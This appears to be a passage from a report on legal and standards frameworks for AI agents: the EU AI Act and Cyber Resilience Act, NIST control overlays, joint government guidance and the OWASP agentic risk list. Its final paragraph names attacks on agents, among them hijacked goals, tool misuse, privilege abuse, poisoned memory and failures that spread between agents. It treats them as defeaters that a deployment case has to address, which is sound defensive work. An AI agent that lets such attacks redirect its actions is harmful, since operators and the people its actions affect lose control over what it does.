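The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, sets the dates for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, and the later one to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, logs, human oversight and protection against attack.

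The AI Act affects the three example agents differently. Its high-risk requirements do not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, although the European Commission must take them into account when writing new vehicle rules. A robot maker has to read the amended Act together with the Machinery Regulation. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, which might cover an agent that protects emergency calls but may not cover one that only balances network traffic. The operator should settle this before writing the assurance case, because it affects which records and controls the case must include.

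The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must already report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must also design products securely and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period. The law excludes products covered by the EU's type-approval regulation on vehicle safety, which has its own cybersecurity requirements. A warehouse robot or a network router can therefore fall under the Act, while a delivery van does not. An agent that an operator builds only for its own use is generally outside the law too, because the operator does not place it on the market.

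In the United States, the most detailed plan for agent security controls is NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS). An overlay adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to a particular use. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The project page still lists the overlays for single agents and multi-agent systems as proposed, and its most developed draft is an outline for predictive AI. Federal agencies must follow NIST's general catalogue, but private operators usually do not have to.

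NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative aims to address the interoperability, identity and security of agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). ExecutiveGov lists the initiative's priorities as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. These priorities do not create duties for operators.

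The joint guidance is the most cautious of these documents. Agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released it on 1 May 2026, according to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), which co-wrote it. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also warn that current evaluations are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly represent real use. Reading alarms could count as low-risk, but ordering a fleet-wide update or changing core routing would not. An operator may legally depart from this advice, but it should explain why in its assurance case.

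OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten major risks for agentic applications, including hijacked goals, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory, and failures that spread between agents. The list does not give probabilities or test results, so it cannot establish that an agent is safe. An operator can use it to look for missing defeaters, which are reasons the case for deployment might fail. For example, poisoned memory is a reason to count all the network agent's changes that one false entry could influence, even if they occur under different tickets or weeks apart.
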